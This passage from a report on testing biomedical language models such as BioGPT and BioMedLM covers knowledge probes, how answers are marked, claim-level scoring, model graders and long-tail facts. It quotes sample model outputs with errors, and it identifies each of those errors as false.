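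Meng and colleagues therefore trained the models further, for less than a minute. They cut 10,000 PubMed sentences in half and trained each model to match the beginnings to the endings. Then they gave it an unfinished medical fact and searched a list of medical names for the one whose representation in the model was most similar to that of the unfinished fact. BioBERT's Acc@10 rose from 3.0% to 15.5%, and PubMedBERT reached 24.3%. The researchers argue that the models already contained the knowledge, because training on Wikipedia sentences worked about as well.

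This is good evidence that ordinary probes underestimate what a model has stored. But the lower figure may be more relevant to someone who types questions into BioGPT, because a fact that appears only after extra training and a search through a fixed list of names is of no use to them.

### Models that write from left to right

Nearly all the models in these tests fill in blanks using the text on both sides of the gap. BioGPT and BioMedLM predict each token only from the text before it, so a template for testing them has to end with the answer. BioLAMA's template for causes, "[Y] causes [X]", would have to be changed to something like "[X] is caused by [Y]".

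The assessor can let the model write its answer, as Yi and colleagues did with questions made from SNOMED CT, a database of clinical terms. The answer can be any length, so the assessor doesn't have to fix the number of blanks in advance. But the model may keep writing past the answer, and a program that only looks for the accepted name, such as "insulin", would mark "insulin is not recommended" as correct.

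The alternative is to rank complete statements. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) fills in the template with each of several possible answers, computes the model's probability for each whole statement, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. For a left-to-right model, the log-probability of a statement is the sum of the same token log-probabilities that training uses. This method works for answers of any length, and *BEAR* adapts it to fill-in-the-blank models so that one test can compare both types.

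Summing the log-probabilities of a drug name's tokens puts long names at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the total. Suppose one drug's name is a single token with a probability of 2%, and another's is two tokens with 5% each. The short name has the higher sum (−3.9 against −6.0), but the long name has the higher average per token (−3.0 against −3.9). *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), a study of drug facts, uses the average. Neither rule is clearly right, so an assessor should check whether the results depend on which one is used.

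Ranking also makes the task easier, as multiple choice does in exams. Rayeed and colleagues call a ranking score an upper bound on what the model could recall in a free-form answer.

### Marking the answers

Whether Bio-LM's answers for influenza count as correct depends on how they are marked. With exact matching against the simplified list above, zanamivir and peramivir are correct, but "oseltamivir or peramivir" is an error because no drug has that name. A stricter marker might also require "zanamivir" to match a brand name. Yi and colleagues connected their facts to PubMed papers with a program that links synonyms, such as "hypertension" and "high blood pressure", and the same technique can be used for marking.

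The lists of accepted answers are also incomplete. Meng and colleagues asked an expert in cell biology to rate 150 of PubMedBERT's answers to 15 MedLAMA queries. UMLS listed 13 of the answers as correct, and the expert judged another 20 to be perfect, which raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 22%. With one expert and 15 queries, the correction is imprecise, but an error of this size could be larger than the difference between two models. An assessor should have someone check a sample of the answers marked wrong.

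How many answers to count depends on how the model is used. Acc@1 better reflects the accuracy that someone reading a single continuation would get. Acc@5 suits a researcher who will check a list of candidates, but it gives full credit to the influenza list even though that list includes doxycycline, an antibiotic that doesn't treat the flu.

Influenza is also an example of a one-to-many fact, and for these it is more informative to compare whole sets, as *Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?* (2025) does with the drugs that a model names and those in a reference database. If *G* is the set of drugs that the model names and *K* the accepted set, then

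$$\text{precision}=\frac{|G\cap K|}{|G|},\qquad \text{share found}=\frac{|G\cap K|}{|K|}$$

With exact matching, Bio-LM's precision on influenza is 2/5 and its share found is 2/3. These two measures can differ widely. *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) reports that GPT-4, given a single prompt, found 14% of the 1,145 treatments that a physician-curated catalogue lists for 91 diseases. The catalogue averages almost 13 drugs per disease, so a model that named two drugs for each disease, all of them correct, would find only 16%.

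Accuracy also depends on how the prompt is worded. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching for better prompts, and concluded that any one wording gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. Cao and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They found that for people's places of work, "x was born in y" scored 40%, while "x used to work in y" scored 11%. The birthplace prompt scored higher, even though it is about the wrong fact, because it steers BERT towards the cities that are common answers in the test.

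The objection is convincing, so an assessor shouldn't report only the best score from many wordings. Sung and colleagues at least chose their templates using facts kept separate from the test. Since users phrase questions in their own way, the average score over several natural wordings better predicts what they will get. A stable score alone is weak evidence that a model knows the facts, however. When Sung and colleagues replaced subjects with synonyms, BERT's score varied least, but BERT also had the strongest prompt bias and may have been ignoring the subject.

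### Treatments and contraindications in newer tests

Researchers have since tested larger left-to-right models on treatment relations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, turned UMLS triples into true or false statements, with three false ones for each true one, so answering "false" every time would score 75%. Meditron-7B, a medical model, judged 82% correctly, about as many as OpenAI's GPT models of the time (83%) and more than the general Llama 3 models (68%). The share of true statements accepted is a more useful measure, and it was 74% for Meditron and only 39% for the Llama models. Many of the false statements, such as one that a multivitamin contains the cholesterol drug Lipitor, were also easy to reject because Li and colleagues made them by swapping in random terms of the same type.

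Meditron did much worse on a harder task. *MHGraphBench* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could classify a drug as an approved treatment for a mental disorder, an off-label treatment (one outside its official approval), contraindicated (unsafe for patients with that condition) or unrelated. Meditron got 25% right, the score expected from random guessing, and three other biomedical models scored between 21% and 28%. The best result was 58.6%, from GPT-5.2, a general model that OpenAI has since superseded. Part of the gap may reflect answer format, because the models had to reply with a single letter. Some small models failed even when asked whether a term was a drug, a disease or a gene. Contraindications were the hardest relation on average.

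LABEL points to a possible reason. Rayeed and colleagues tested five general models from the Qwen2.5 family with five-option questions on 600 treatments and 600 contraindications. Accuracy on treatments rose from 31.5% for the smallest model to 49.8% for the largest. Accuracy on contraindications rose only from 22.2% to 27.2%, against 20% for guessing. After the correction for guessing, the largest model scored about 37% on treatments and 9% on contraindications.

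The researchers also searched up to 40 PubMed abstracts for each of 574 drugs. The abstracts named 26% of the conditions the drugs treat but only 11% of their contraindications, although half of the search targeted papers about harm. The link to the Qwen models' results is only a correlation, because their training text is not public. Still, BioGPT was trained only on PubMed titles and abstracts, so a good score on what drugs treat would be weak evidence that it can recall contraindications.

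## Checking the text the models write

In a probing test, the assessor chooses the fact and lists the accepted answers beforehand. Free text has no such list, so someone has to pick out each claim and look it up, and a paragraph about a drug can contain ten. Luo and colleagues printed twelve samples of BioGPT's free text next to GPT-2's, but they reported no objective measure and considered only whether the text was meaningful and fluent. Several of the samples they presented as successes are false.

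### BioGPT's published samples

Seven of the samples begin with the name of a drug or, in one case, a protein.

| Opening | BioGPT's description | What it really is | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAK-3 | An enzyme of the Janus kinase family that helps regulate cell growth and survival | An enzyme of that family, active mainly in immune cells | Broadly right |
| Xylazine | A sedative and painkiller for animals that activates alpha-2 receptors | The same | Broadly right |
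| Psoralen | Part of a light treatment for psoriasis that carries a risk of skin cancer | A plant compound that makes skin sensitive to ultraviolet light, used in that treatment | Broadly right |
| Bicalutamide | An androgen-receptor blocker for three stages of prostate cancer, each with a condition about docetaxel | An androgen-receptor blocker for metastatic prostate cancer | Partly wrong |
| Apricitabine | An approved drug for leukaemia and related blood disorders | An experimental HIV drug | Wrong |
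| CP-673451 | An anti-inflammatory compound that inhibits two enzymes, neutrophil elastase and cathepsin G | An experimental cancer compound that inhibits the receptors for PDGF, a growth factor | Wrong |
| BIIB-021 | An anti-inflammatory compound that blocks the bradykinin B2 receptor | An experimental cancer drug that inhibits HSP90, a protein that helps other proteins keep their shape | Wrong |

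BioGPT's descriptions of JAK-3 and xylazine are right on the main point but weak on detail. The JAK-3 sentence lists functions that would fit many enzymes and doesn't mention the immune system, although children born without working JAK-3 have almost no immune defences. For xylazine, BioGPT also wrote that researchers had not extensively studied the drug's effects on the heart and circulation of dogs, but veterinary journals have published such studies since the 1970s.

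The bicalutamide sample describes the drug's action correctly but is mostly wrong about its use. US regulators approved bicalutamide in 1995 for metastatic prostate cancer, for use with a second drug that suppresses testosterone. The label has no condition about docetaxel, which wasn't approved for prostate cancer until 2004. It doesn't cover early-stage cancer either, although some countries allow a higher dose for tumours that have grown just beyond the prostate. The docetaxel condition fits enzalutamide, a newer drug with the same target, which US regulators first approved in 2012 for patients who had already received docetaxel. BioGPT may have merged the two drugs because abstracts describe them in similar words.

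In the last three rows, BioGPT is wrong about what the drug is. It described apricitabine as a form of decitabine, a drug for blood disorders. The two names share an ending, but emtricitabine, a common HIV drug, has it too. The codes CP-673451 and BIIB-021 don't indicate what the compounds do, yet BioGPT gave a precise target for each and described animal experiments, on lung injury for one and arthritis for the other. The parts it got right, such as "orally active", are true of many compounds described in journals.

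Luo and colleagues presented BioGPT's output for these rare names as a strength. GPT-2 had continued "CP-673451" by counting up to 50 and had treated "BIIB-021" as the name of a PDF file, whereas BioGPT, they wrote, could still generate text that described the names or was highly related to them. They had taken the names from a test set of drug–target triples, so they could easily have checked BioGPT's text against the annotated targets. GPT-2's output is useless but harmless, because it is obviously not pharmacology. A researcher who believed BioGPT, however, might buy CP-673451 to block elastase and run an experiment on the wrong target.

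Seven samples are too few to estimate an error rate, and Luo and colleagues chose which ones to print. But they were introducing a new model, so they had little reason to pick its worst output.

The other five samples concern COVID-19, and two of them contain impossible numbers. In one, BioGPT gave more than 800,000 cases and as many deaths for 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization counted about 118,000 cases and 4,291 deaths. In the other, the virus has infected more than 390,000 people and killed more than 250,000. Both of these figures were correct at some point, but not at the same time. The world passed 390,000 confirmed cases in late March 2020, when fewer than 20,000 people had died, and 250,000 deaths in early May, when there were about 3.5 million cases. Abstracts from different weeks gave different counts, and BioGPT had no way to keep the figures from one date together.

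A third sample names hydroxychloroquine as the drug that can treat COVID-19, a claim that was already out of date when BioGPT's training text ended. A fourth correctly reports that US regulators had approved remdesivir. The fifth, which begins with the Omicron variants, says that researchers had isolated them from patients and shown them to be highly pathogenic in mice and ferrets. Omicron appeared in late 2021, almost a year after the training text ended, so that text could not have included such experiments. Later experiments found that Omicron caused milder disease in mice than earlier variants. Luo and colleagues acknowledged that neither BioGPT nor GPT-2 had any information about Omicron, but still described BioGPT's text as more fluent and relevant.

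BioMedLM's developers published five answers from the version they had fine-tuned on patients' questions. They considered the answers generally accurate but found errors in the numbers. One answer gives the share of people in the United States with vitamin D deficiency as about 1 in 10, while the developers put it at 35%. The share depends on which blood level counts as deficient. In US survey data for 2011 to 2014, about 5% of people fell below a low cut-off and about 23% below a higher one. The answer doesn't give a cut-off, so a reader can't tell which definition of deficiency "1 in 10" refers to.

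Other answers in the set leave out important information, which a check of each sentence would miss. Asked how to stop diarrhoea, BioMedLM recommended treating the cause, with antibiotics for an infection, but left out the most important advice, to drink fluids. Asked how to unclog ears, it suggested medicated drops, surgically inserted tubes and an operation, but didn't mention earwax. Measured in the same way as the lists of drugs, such an answer can have high precision but include only a small share of what it should.

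### The same question in different words

In March 2023, the technology news site Futurism published a test of BioGPT. When asked how many ghosts haunt the average American hospital, BioGPT produced the figure 1.4 and cited nonexistent data from the American Hospital Association. When asked how ghosts affect the length of a hospital stay, it generated the claim that patients who see the ghosts of their relatives have worse outcomes than patients who see unrelated ghosts.

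BioGPT's answers about ghosts are weak evidence about its medical knowledge, because the questions assume that ghosts exist. Journal articles rarely open by denying that their subject is real, so a model that imitates them will tend to accept the premise. The answers are better evidence that BioGPT invents sources and statistics, since it gave both for a subject that has none. Futurism found that it also invented citations and studies to support its other claims.

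The errors about vaccines are more serious. In answer to one question, BioGPT wrote that vaccines are "one of the possible causes of autism". After a slight change to the wording, it wrote that they are not the cause, but falsely added that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been withdrawn from the US market over concerns about autism. After another small change, it falsely wrote that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recently reported a possible link.

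Even a checker without medical training can see that the first two answers can't both be right. Asking the same question in several ways is therefore an easy first test, but it misses errors that the model repeats each time. BioGPT often repeated the same false answer in a later study of fungi.

Futurism's article doesn't give the number of questions asked or the share of answers that were false, and journalists tend to print the most striking examples. The test shows that BioGPT can produce false statements, but not how often. Microsoft declined to answer directly when Futurism asked about accuracy, and replied that BioGPT was for researchers and "not intended to be used as a consumer-facing diagnostic tool". Hoifung Poon, one of BioGPT's creators, called it a research project that Microsoft had released so that others could verify the work. Katie Link, a medical student and an engineer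 at Hugging Face, which hosted an online version of BioGPT, said the model was not ready for deployment and suggested adding a clear disclaimer about its limits and purpose, which it lacked at the time.

### Graded answers about ten compounds

Measuring an error rate requires a fixed set of questions and graders who mark every answer. Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2024) used both to test BioGPT and BioGPT-Large in *Large Language Models, Scientific Knowledge and Factuality*. They gave eleven models 15 prompts for each of ten chemical compounds that fungi produce, five of which have antibiotic activity, and got 1,650 answers.

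Four prompts test whether the model can define the compound. One is just the compound's name, and the other three add "is", "is a compound" or "is a substance". The other eleven test whether the model can name the fungus that makes the compound, with openings such as "Ergosterol is produced by the fungus". The models had no source text, so the prompts test recall. PubMed lists several papers for each compound–fungus pair, all from before 2019, so both BioGPT models had probably trained on the facts.

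Grading has three steps, and an answer that fails one goes no further.

1. A non-expert checks that the text is fluent, coherent and relevant to the prompt.
2. An expert checks that it is true. For the fungus prompts, the expert first checks the name of the fungus and then the rest of the text.
3. The expert checks that the answer is specific to the compound.

Wysocka and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it passes the first step but fails the second. The first step removed 33% of the definitions and 46% of the fungus answers, and they say this saves experts' time. But two reviewers with doctorates in relevant fields carried out all three steps, so the study doesn't show that non-experts would reject the same answers.

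The third step matters a great deal for BioGPT. The table gives each model's definitions under its best prompt and all 110 of that model's answers to the fungus prompts.

| Model | Definitions: true (of 10) | Definitions: true and specific | Correct fungus (of 110) | Whole answer true | Whole answer true and specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioGPT | 5 | 1 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| BioGPT-Large | 4 | 4 | 44 | 18 | 14 |
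| GPT-3 | 4 | 4 | 26 | 15 | 15 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 | 2 | 31 | 14 | 14 |
| ChatGPT | 7 | 6 | 49 | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 8 | 56 | 48 | 48 |

One of BioGPT's five true definitions was "Flavasperone is a compound with a wide range of pharmacological properties". BioGPT wrote nearly the same about other compounds, and the sentence would be true of thousands of substances. Of the five, only the definition of aphidicolin was informative. It correctly described the compound as blocking DNA replication by inhibiting the enzyme DNA polymerase alpha. With a different prompt, BioGPT wrote that aphidicolin inhibits polymerases alpha and beta, which the graders marked false because the drug has no effect on beta.

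BioGPT-Large's definitions were more specific, which made its errors harder to notice. It described chloromonilicin as a new antibiotic from a strain of *Streptomyces*, active against certain bacteria and fungi. *Streptomyces* is a group of bacteria that produce many antibiotics, so the statement is plausible, but chloromonilicin comes from fungi. Of BioGPT-Large's false definitions, 28% named the wrong producer. All 20 definitions it wrote after "is a compound" and "is a substance" passed the first step, so a reader judging by style would have accepted them, but only 7 were true.

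The fungus prompts also show that a test of a single fact can miss errors in the rest of the answer. BioGPT-Large named a correct fungus 44 times, almost as often as ChatGPT (49), but its whole answer was true only 18 times, compared with 35 for ChatGPT and 48 for GPT-4. More than half of BioGPT-Large's correct names came with a false statement.

### Why BioGPT kept answering *Aspergillus*

BioGPT named a fungus in 57 of its 110 answers. In 45 of those, the fungus was *Aspergillus*, a common mould found in homes and hospitals, and 11 of the 45 were correct. Wysocka and colleagues attribute this to the training text. PubMed lists almost 60,000 papers on *Aspergillus*, ten times as many as on ergosterol, the most-cited of the ten compounds. *Aspergillus* is therefore a likely continuation of "is produced by the fungus" for almost any compound.

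This is the prompt bias that Sung and colleagues measured in other biomedical models. Comparing BioGPT with a program that always answers "*Aspergillus*" indicates that the compound's name contributed little. Wysocka and colleagues' data link *Aspergillus* to three of the ten compounds, and the graders accepted the bare name for at least one of them. If they had accepted it for all three, the program would have been right 33 times out of 110. BioGPT was right 15 times, partly because it often named no fungus and partly because it added wrong species names. It also answered "*Ergoderma lucidum*", a fungus that doesn't exist. The name looks like a blend of ergosterol and *Ganoderma lucidum*, a real mushroom that contains ergosterol.

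Stronger models also had trouble with similar names. GPT-4, ChatGPT and BioGPT-Large all failed to recognise conidiogenone. Wysocka and colleagues think the models confused it with conidiation, the process by which fungi form spores. There are thousands of papers on conidiation and nine on conidiogenone.

### How far the fungus results reach

Ten compounds are a small sample. If a model gets 5 of 10 right, the usual 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from 19% to 81%. For GPT-4's 8 of 10, it runs from 44% to 97%, so the definitions alone don't establish which model is better. The fungus prompts yielded more answers, but the eleven questions about ergosterol don't test independent facts.

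The figures for definitions also overstate the models' accuracy, because Wysocka and colleagues picked each model's best prompt after grading the answers. When the prompt was only the name, or the name followed by "is", BioGPT produced one true definition in 20. Prompt choice affected BioGPT-Large even more on fungi. It named a correct fungus for nine of the ten compounds with at least one of the eleven prompts, but no single prompt worked for more than six. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which prompt gave a correct one.

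Conditions also differed between models. BioGPT's answers stopped after 30 tokens, while ChatGPT wrote several paragraphs and so had more room for both detail and error. Grading was difficult even for specialists, because biologists have described more than 150,000 species of fungi and often rename them. All eleven models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores for GPT-4 and ChatGPT no longer show what general models can do. Microsoft has not changed the two BioGPT models, and the results remain the most direct published evidence of how often their free text is true, at least in this area of biology.

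### Reviews written from a title

BioMedLM has had no comparable test, but experts have commented on its longer text. In *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of LLMs for Medical Systematic Reviews*, Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 people with experience of systematic reviews, which collect and weigh all the studies on a medical question. In February 2023, the researchers gave the titles of 32 recent reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for such reviews, to BioMedLM, ChatGPT and Galactica, a scientific language model from Meta. Galactica received each title in two formats, making 128 texts in all. The models had no studies to summarise, so they had to write from recall. They could not have copied the reviews, which were newer than their training text.

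Before the interviews, Yun and colleagues sorted the faults in the 128 texts. They recorded 111 cases of short or incomplete text, 107 in which a text contradicted itself or the real review, and 63 of other undesirable output, such as invented references, misspellings or an abstract of a single study in place of a review. They found only 27 cases of agreement with the real review, some of which matched only in the number of studies reported. The counts combine all three models, and half the texts came from Galactica, so they don't show BioMedLM's error rate.

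The BioMedLM text that Yun and colleagues showed to experts was about calcium and vitamin D for bone density in premenopausal women. It cites studies by author and year, discusses a limitation and recommends daily amounts, as a real review would. But it describes a study of 238 women that included 123 having fertility treatment and 116 with another condition, which makes 239. It reports insufficient evidence that calcium supplements benefit bones, and in the next sentence describes a significant improvement after one to two years. It then recommends calcium with vitamin D as more effective than calcium alone. The actual Cochrane review found that the supplements, alone or together, make little or no difference in healthy premenopausal women.

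An epidemiologist who read this text objected mainly that it covered only part of the evidence and didn't assess the risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a study had distorted its result. Readers need that assessment to judge how much weight to give a cited trial, even if the citation is real and the numbers are correct.

All 16 participants in Yun and colleagues' study found at least some of the models' texts almost indistinguishable from real reviews at first glance. They also agreed that the models were not ready to write such reviews directly, mainly because the texts were hard to verify. About half thought that a model could help with a first draft. One warned that verifying every number might take as much time as the model saved. Yun and colleagues stress that they studied experts' views and did not evaluate the models. Each participant read at most three texts, and the prompts were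 deliberately simple.

### Splitting an answer into claims

The BioMedLM review text is partly true and partly false, so giving it a single mark would discard most of the information. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) score long answers claim by claim in *DAHL*. They had GPT-4 write exam-style questions from 2,519 PubMed Central articles and removed questions that made sense only to someone who had read the source article, leaving 8,573 questions in 29 categories, from anatomy to surgery.

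A program first removes repeated and unfinished sentences from a model's answer. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then splits the rest into short statements with one piece of information each. A third program, which can search the web, marks each statement as true or false. The final score is

$$\text{DAHL score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{t_i}{n_i}$$

where *N* is the number of answers, *n<sub>i</sub>* the number of claims in answer *i*, and *t<sub>i</sub>* the number of those claims marked true. This is the average precision of an answer.

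The score for a sentence depends on how it is split into claims. BioGPT's sentence on bicalutamide can be divided into five: the brand name is Casodex, the drug blocks the androgen receptor, and it is approved for each of three stages of cancer under a condition involving docetaxel. Only the first two are true, so the score is 40%. But the drug is approved for one of those stages, metastatic cancer that still responds to hormone treatment, and only the condition attached to that approval is false. Counting the approval and its condition as separate claims gives three true claims out of six, or 50%.

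Seo and colleagues tested 13 versions of general models but neither BioGPT nor BioMedLM.

| Model | Parameters | DAHL score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not disclosed | 93.7% |
| Qwen-2 | 72 billion | 90.0% |
| Qwen-2 | 7 billion | 88.7% |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 84.0% |
| Dolly-v2 | 3 billion | 82.5% |
| Qwen-2 | 0.5 billion | 76.1% |
| MPT | 7 billion | 73.6% |

Larger models usually did better within a family, but the gains shrank above 7 or 8 billion parameters. Predicting BioMedLM's score from its 2.7 billion parameters would be risky, because the two models closest to it in size scored 82% to 84%, while MPT, with more than twice as many parameters, came last.

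These scores are high because they count every claim, including easy ones, and a long answer can still be unreliable. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each with a 93.7% chance of being true, and errors occur independently. The chance that the answer has no errors is 0.937<sup>20</sup>, or about 27%. If each claim has an 84% chance of being true, it is about 3%. Real errors tend to cluster because one error leads to others, so more answers would be entirely correct than this calculation suggests, and the remaining answers would contain more errors.

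The DAHL score doesn't penalise omissions, so BioMedLM's advice on diarrhoea could score well despite its omissions. It also excludes replies such as "I don't know", and drops an entire answer if the checking program returns no clear verdict on one of its claims. Dropping these answers could favour models whose doubtful statements are too obscure to check. All claims carry equal weight, so a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong date.

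### Programs and experts as graders

DAHL's scores are only as reliable as the program that checks the claims. To test it, two people independently broke down and checked 99 answers using reliable biomedical sources. Their scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the automatic ones, which means the automatic score accounts for about 30% (0.55 squared) of the variation in the human score. That is enough to compare averages over thousands of answers, but not to decide whether to trust a particular answer. Seo and colleagues don't describe the two annotators as medical experts, so agreement with specialists could be higher or lower.

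The human annotators and the program disagreed partly because splitting can produce statements that make sense only in context, such as "This patient is not aware of the procedure". The annotators used the surrounding sentences, while the program tended to mark such statements as false or unknown.

Studies of automatic grading often report simple agreement, which can be misleading when most claims are true. If 90% of claims are true, a program that accepts everything agrees with an expert 90% of the time and catches no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

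$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader marks a claim as true. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For the program that accepts everything, *p<sub>o</sub>* and *p<sub>e</sub>* are both 0.9, so kappa is 0.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.65 for agreement between medical experts and a recent DeepSeek model when grading open-ended exam answers. The experts concentrated on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically. The model relied more on whether an answer used the same words as the reference answer, and it often missed errors on points the reference didn't cover. Such a grader would be poorly suited to checking BioGPT's answers, which tend to follow a correct opening with false details.

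How closely model graders agree with people also depends on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies in which one language model graded the output of another. Agreement with people was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documents such as clinical notes, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The studies used different measures of agreement, so only the broad pattern is reliable. Part of the drop reflects disagreement among experts. In MedHELM, a large set of medical tests, a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 versus 0.43).

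Even the newest models don't grade reliably on every task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared leading models with physicians as graders on five clinical tasks. On emergency-room cases, Anthropic's Claude agreed with physicians 91% of the time, more than the physicians agreed with one another (88%). On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with physicians only about 30% of the time, while Google's Gemini reached 68%. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks.

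Grading is easier when the grader has the source text. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, graders judged whether summaries of cancer research matched the original articles. A panel of five models agreed with a panel of three experts with a kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.43 among the experts themselves. To check BioGPT's statement about BIIB-021 without a source text, a grader must first recall or look up what BIIB-021 is.

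A model that grades from memory may share the tested model's mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that two models trained on similar text can have the same gaps, and that the grader will then accept errors it would make itself. High agreement between them could therefore mean only that they share a gap. Of the 49 studies, 36 used OpenAI's GPT models as graders, and 13 involved no human experts. For BioGPT and BioMedLM, a newer general model with access to drug labels and databases is a safer grader than another model trained on PubMed alone.

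*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking an automatic grader against physicians separately for each criterion. It cites a comparison of five such graders with clinicians, in which even the best grader matched the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Someone assessing BioGPT could have a pharmacologist mark a few hundred claims that the grader has also marked, and record accuracy, omissions and safety separately. The most useful figure would be the share of false claims, as judged by the pharmacologist, that the grader had accepted as true, because those errors would reach readers.

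## Testing rare diseases and seldom-written facts

A language model learns a fact from texts that state it, so it has little to learn from when the fact is seldom written down. In the fungus study, even GPT-4 failed to recognise conidiogenone, a compound with nine papers in PubMed. An average score can hide such failures if most questions concern well-known facts. Researchers therefore sort facts by how often they appear in print and score each group separately.

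Rare diseases and seldom-written facts overlap only partly. Cystic fibrosis is rare but has a large literature, while an unusual side effect of a common drug may appear in only two or three papers. An assessor needs to know whether a test was built around rare diseases or seldom-written facts.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

The usual way to measure how often a fact appears comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, who worked with general quiz questions. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. For a fact with subject *s* and object *o*, the co-occurrence count is

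$$|D(s,o)| = \text{number of documents that mention both } s \text{ and } o$$

Kandpal and colleagues used an entity linker, a program that identifies which person, place or thing a phrase refers to. A plain word search would miss documents that call Dante "Alighieri" and would confuse the city of Florence with people named Florence.

The relevant count is the number of documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents about the subject alone or the number about the answer alone. A model may therefore not have learned a particular fact about a disease, even if much has been written about that disease.

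The accuracy of BLOOM, the largest model in the study at 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to more than 55% on those with about ten thousand. People who answered similar questions with a Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the rare facts, which suggests that those questions were not harder in themselves.

A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence that the documents themselves affect accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues picked 100 questions from each frequency group and deleted every document they had counted as relevant to those questions, about 30% of the training text. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the remaining text and compared it with one trained on the full text. The new model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents, and both models did poorly on questions that had few to begin with.

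The count is only a rough measure of how many documents state the fact. When the researchers read 300 of the counted documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. At that rate, about three of nine counted documents would state the fact.

### CliKT

Yi and colleagues applied this method to medicine. They took knowledge triples from SNOMED CT and searched 37 million PubMed abstracts for the two terms linked by each triple. They used two programs, PubTator to mark the medical terms in the abstracts and SapBERT to match synonyms. The resulting test, CliKT (Clinical Knowledge Triples), covers 21 relations, including treatment, the part of the body a disease affects, the organism that causes a disease and the active ingredient of a medicine.

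Long-tail facts, those with a count below ten, make up 81% of the test set. The table gives the accuracy of BioMedLM and GPT-4o-mini, a small general model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| Abstracts mentioning both halves | Test facts | Share of test | BioMedLM | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 22,952 | 81% | 38.2% | 48.0% |
| 10 to 99 | 4,110 | 14% | 41.8% | 51.9% |
| 100 to 999 | 1,103 | 4% | 43.8% | 61.6% |
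| 1,000 or more | 210 | 0.7% | 43.9% | 62.8% |

These accuracies come from the paper's appendix and don't match its main text. The main text reports that accuracy dropped, in relative terms, by 22.86% for BioMedLM and 16.86% for Llama 2 between facts with at least 1,000 abstracts and long-tail facts. But a fall from 43.93% to 38.23% is a relative drop of only 13.0%. Yi and colleagues don't explain the difference. BioGPT-Large's accuracy also fell as facts became rarer, but they plotted it without printing the figures.

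In the appendix, BioMedLM's accuracy drops by 5.7 percentage points. The top group has only 210 facts, so its accuracy has a 95% margin of 6.7 points either way, which makes the comparison the paper emphasises its least certain. The next group has 1,103 facts and a margin of about 3 points, and BioMedLM did 5.6 points better on it than on long-tail facts. The effect of frequency is therefore probably real, but modest. It is at least as worrying that, by this marking, BioMedLM got more than half of the best-documented facts wrong.

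The counts also don't match BioMedLM's training data. Yi and colleagues counted only abstracts, including recent ones, while BioMedLM was trained on both abstracts and full articles, none newer than summer 2020. A fact with a count of three might appear in dozens of those full articles, or all three abstracts might be too new to have been in the training data. They removed facts with a count of zero from CliKT's training set but don't mention doing so for the test set, so some of the 22,952 long-tail facts may not appear in any abstract.

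Models may also have been able to answer some questions from the wording alone, without training on medical text. Many disease names in SNOMED CT include the affected organ, and one of the tested relations links a disease to that organ. Sung and colleagues removed items whose subject contains the answer when they built BioLAMA, but Yi and colleagues describe no such step.

### Facts with several correct answers

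Yi and colleagues then divided the facts into one-to-one and one-to-many. The models did better on one-to-one facts in every frequency group, and frequency had almost no effect on their accuracy on these facts. BioGPT's accuracy was 116% higher on one-to-one facts than on one-to-many facts. Among long-tail facts, BioMedLM's accuracy was 42% higher on the one-to-one facts. The researchers concluded that models do badly on long-tail facts mainly because most of these facts (90.4%) are one-to-many.

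Their own figures give only weak support for that conclusion, because one-to-many facts are almost as common elsewhere. They make up between 82% and 87% of the other three groups. The effect of this difference on BioMedLM's score can be estimated. If *m* is its accuracy on one-to-many facts in the long tail, then

$$0.904\,m + 0.096 \times 1.42\,m = 38.2\%$$

which gives about 37% for one-to-many facts and 52% for one-to-one facts. Reducing the one-to-many share from 90.4% to 82.3% would raise the average by 1.3 points, less than a quarter of the 5.7-point gap. Most of the gap must have another source, namely that accuracy on one-to-many facts rises with frequency.

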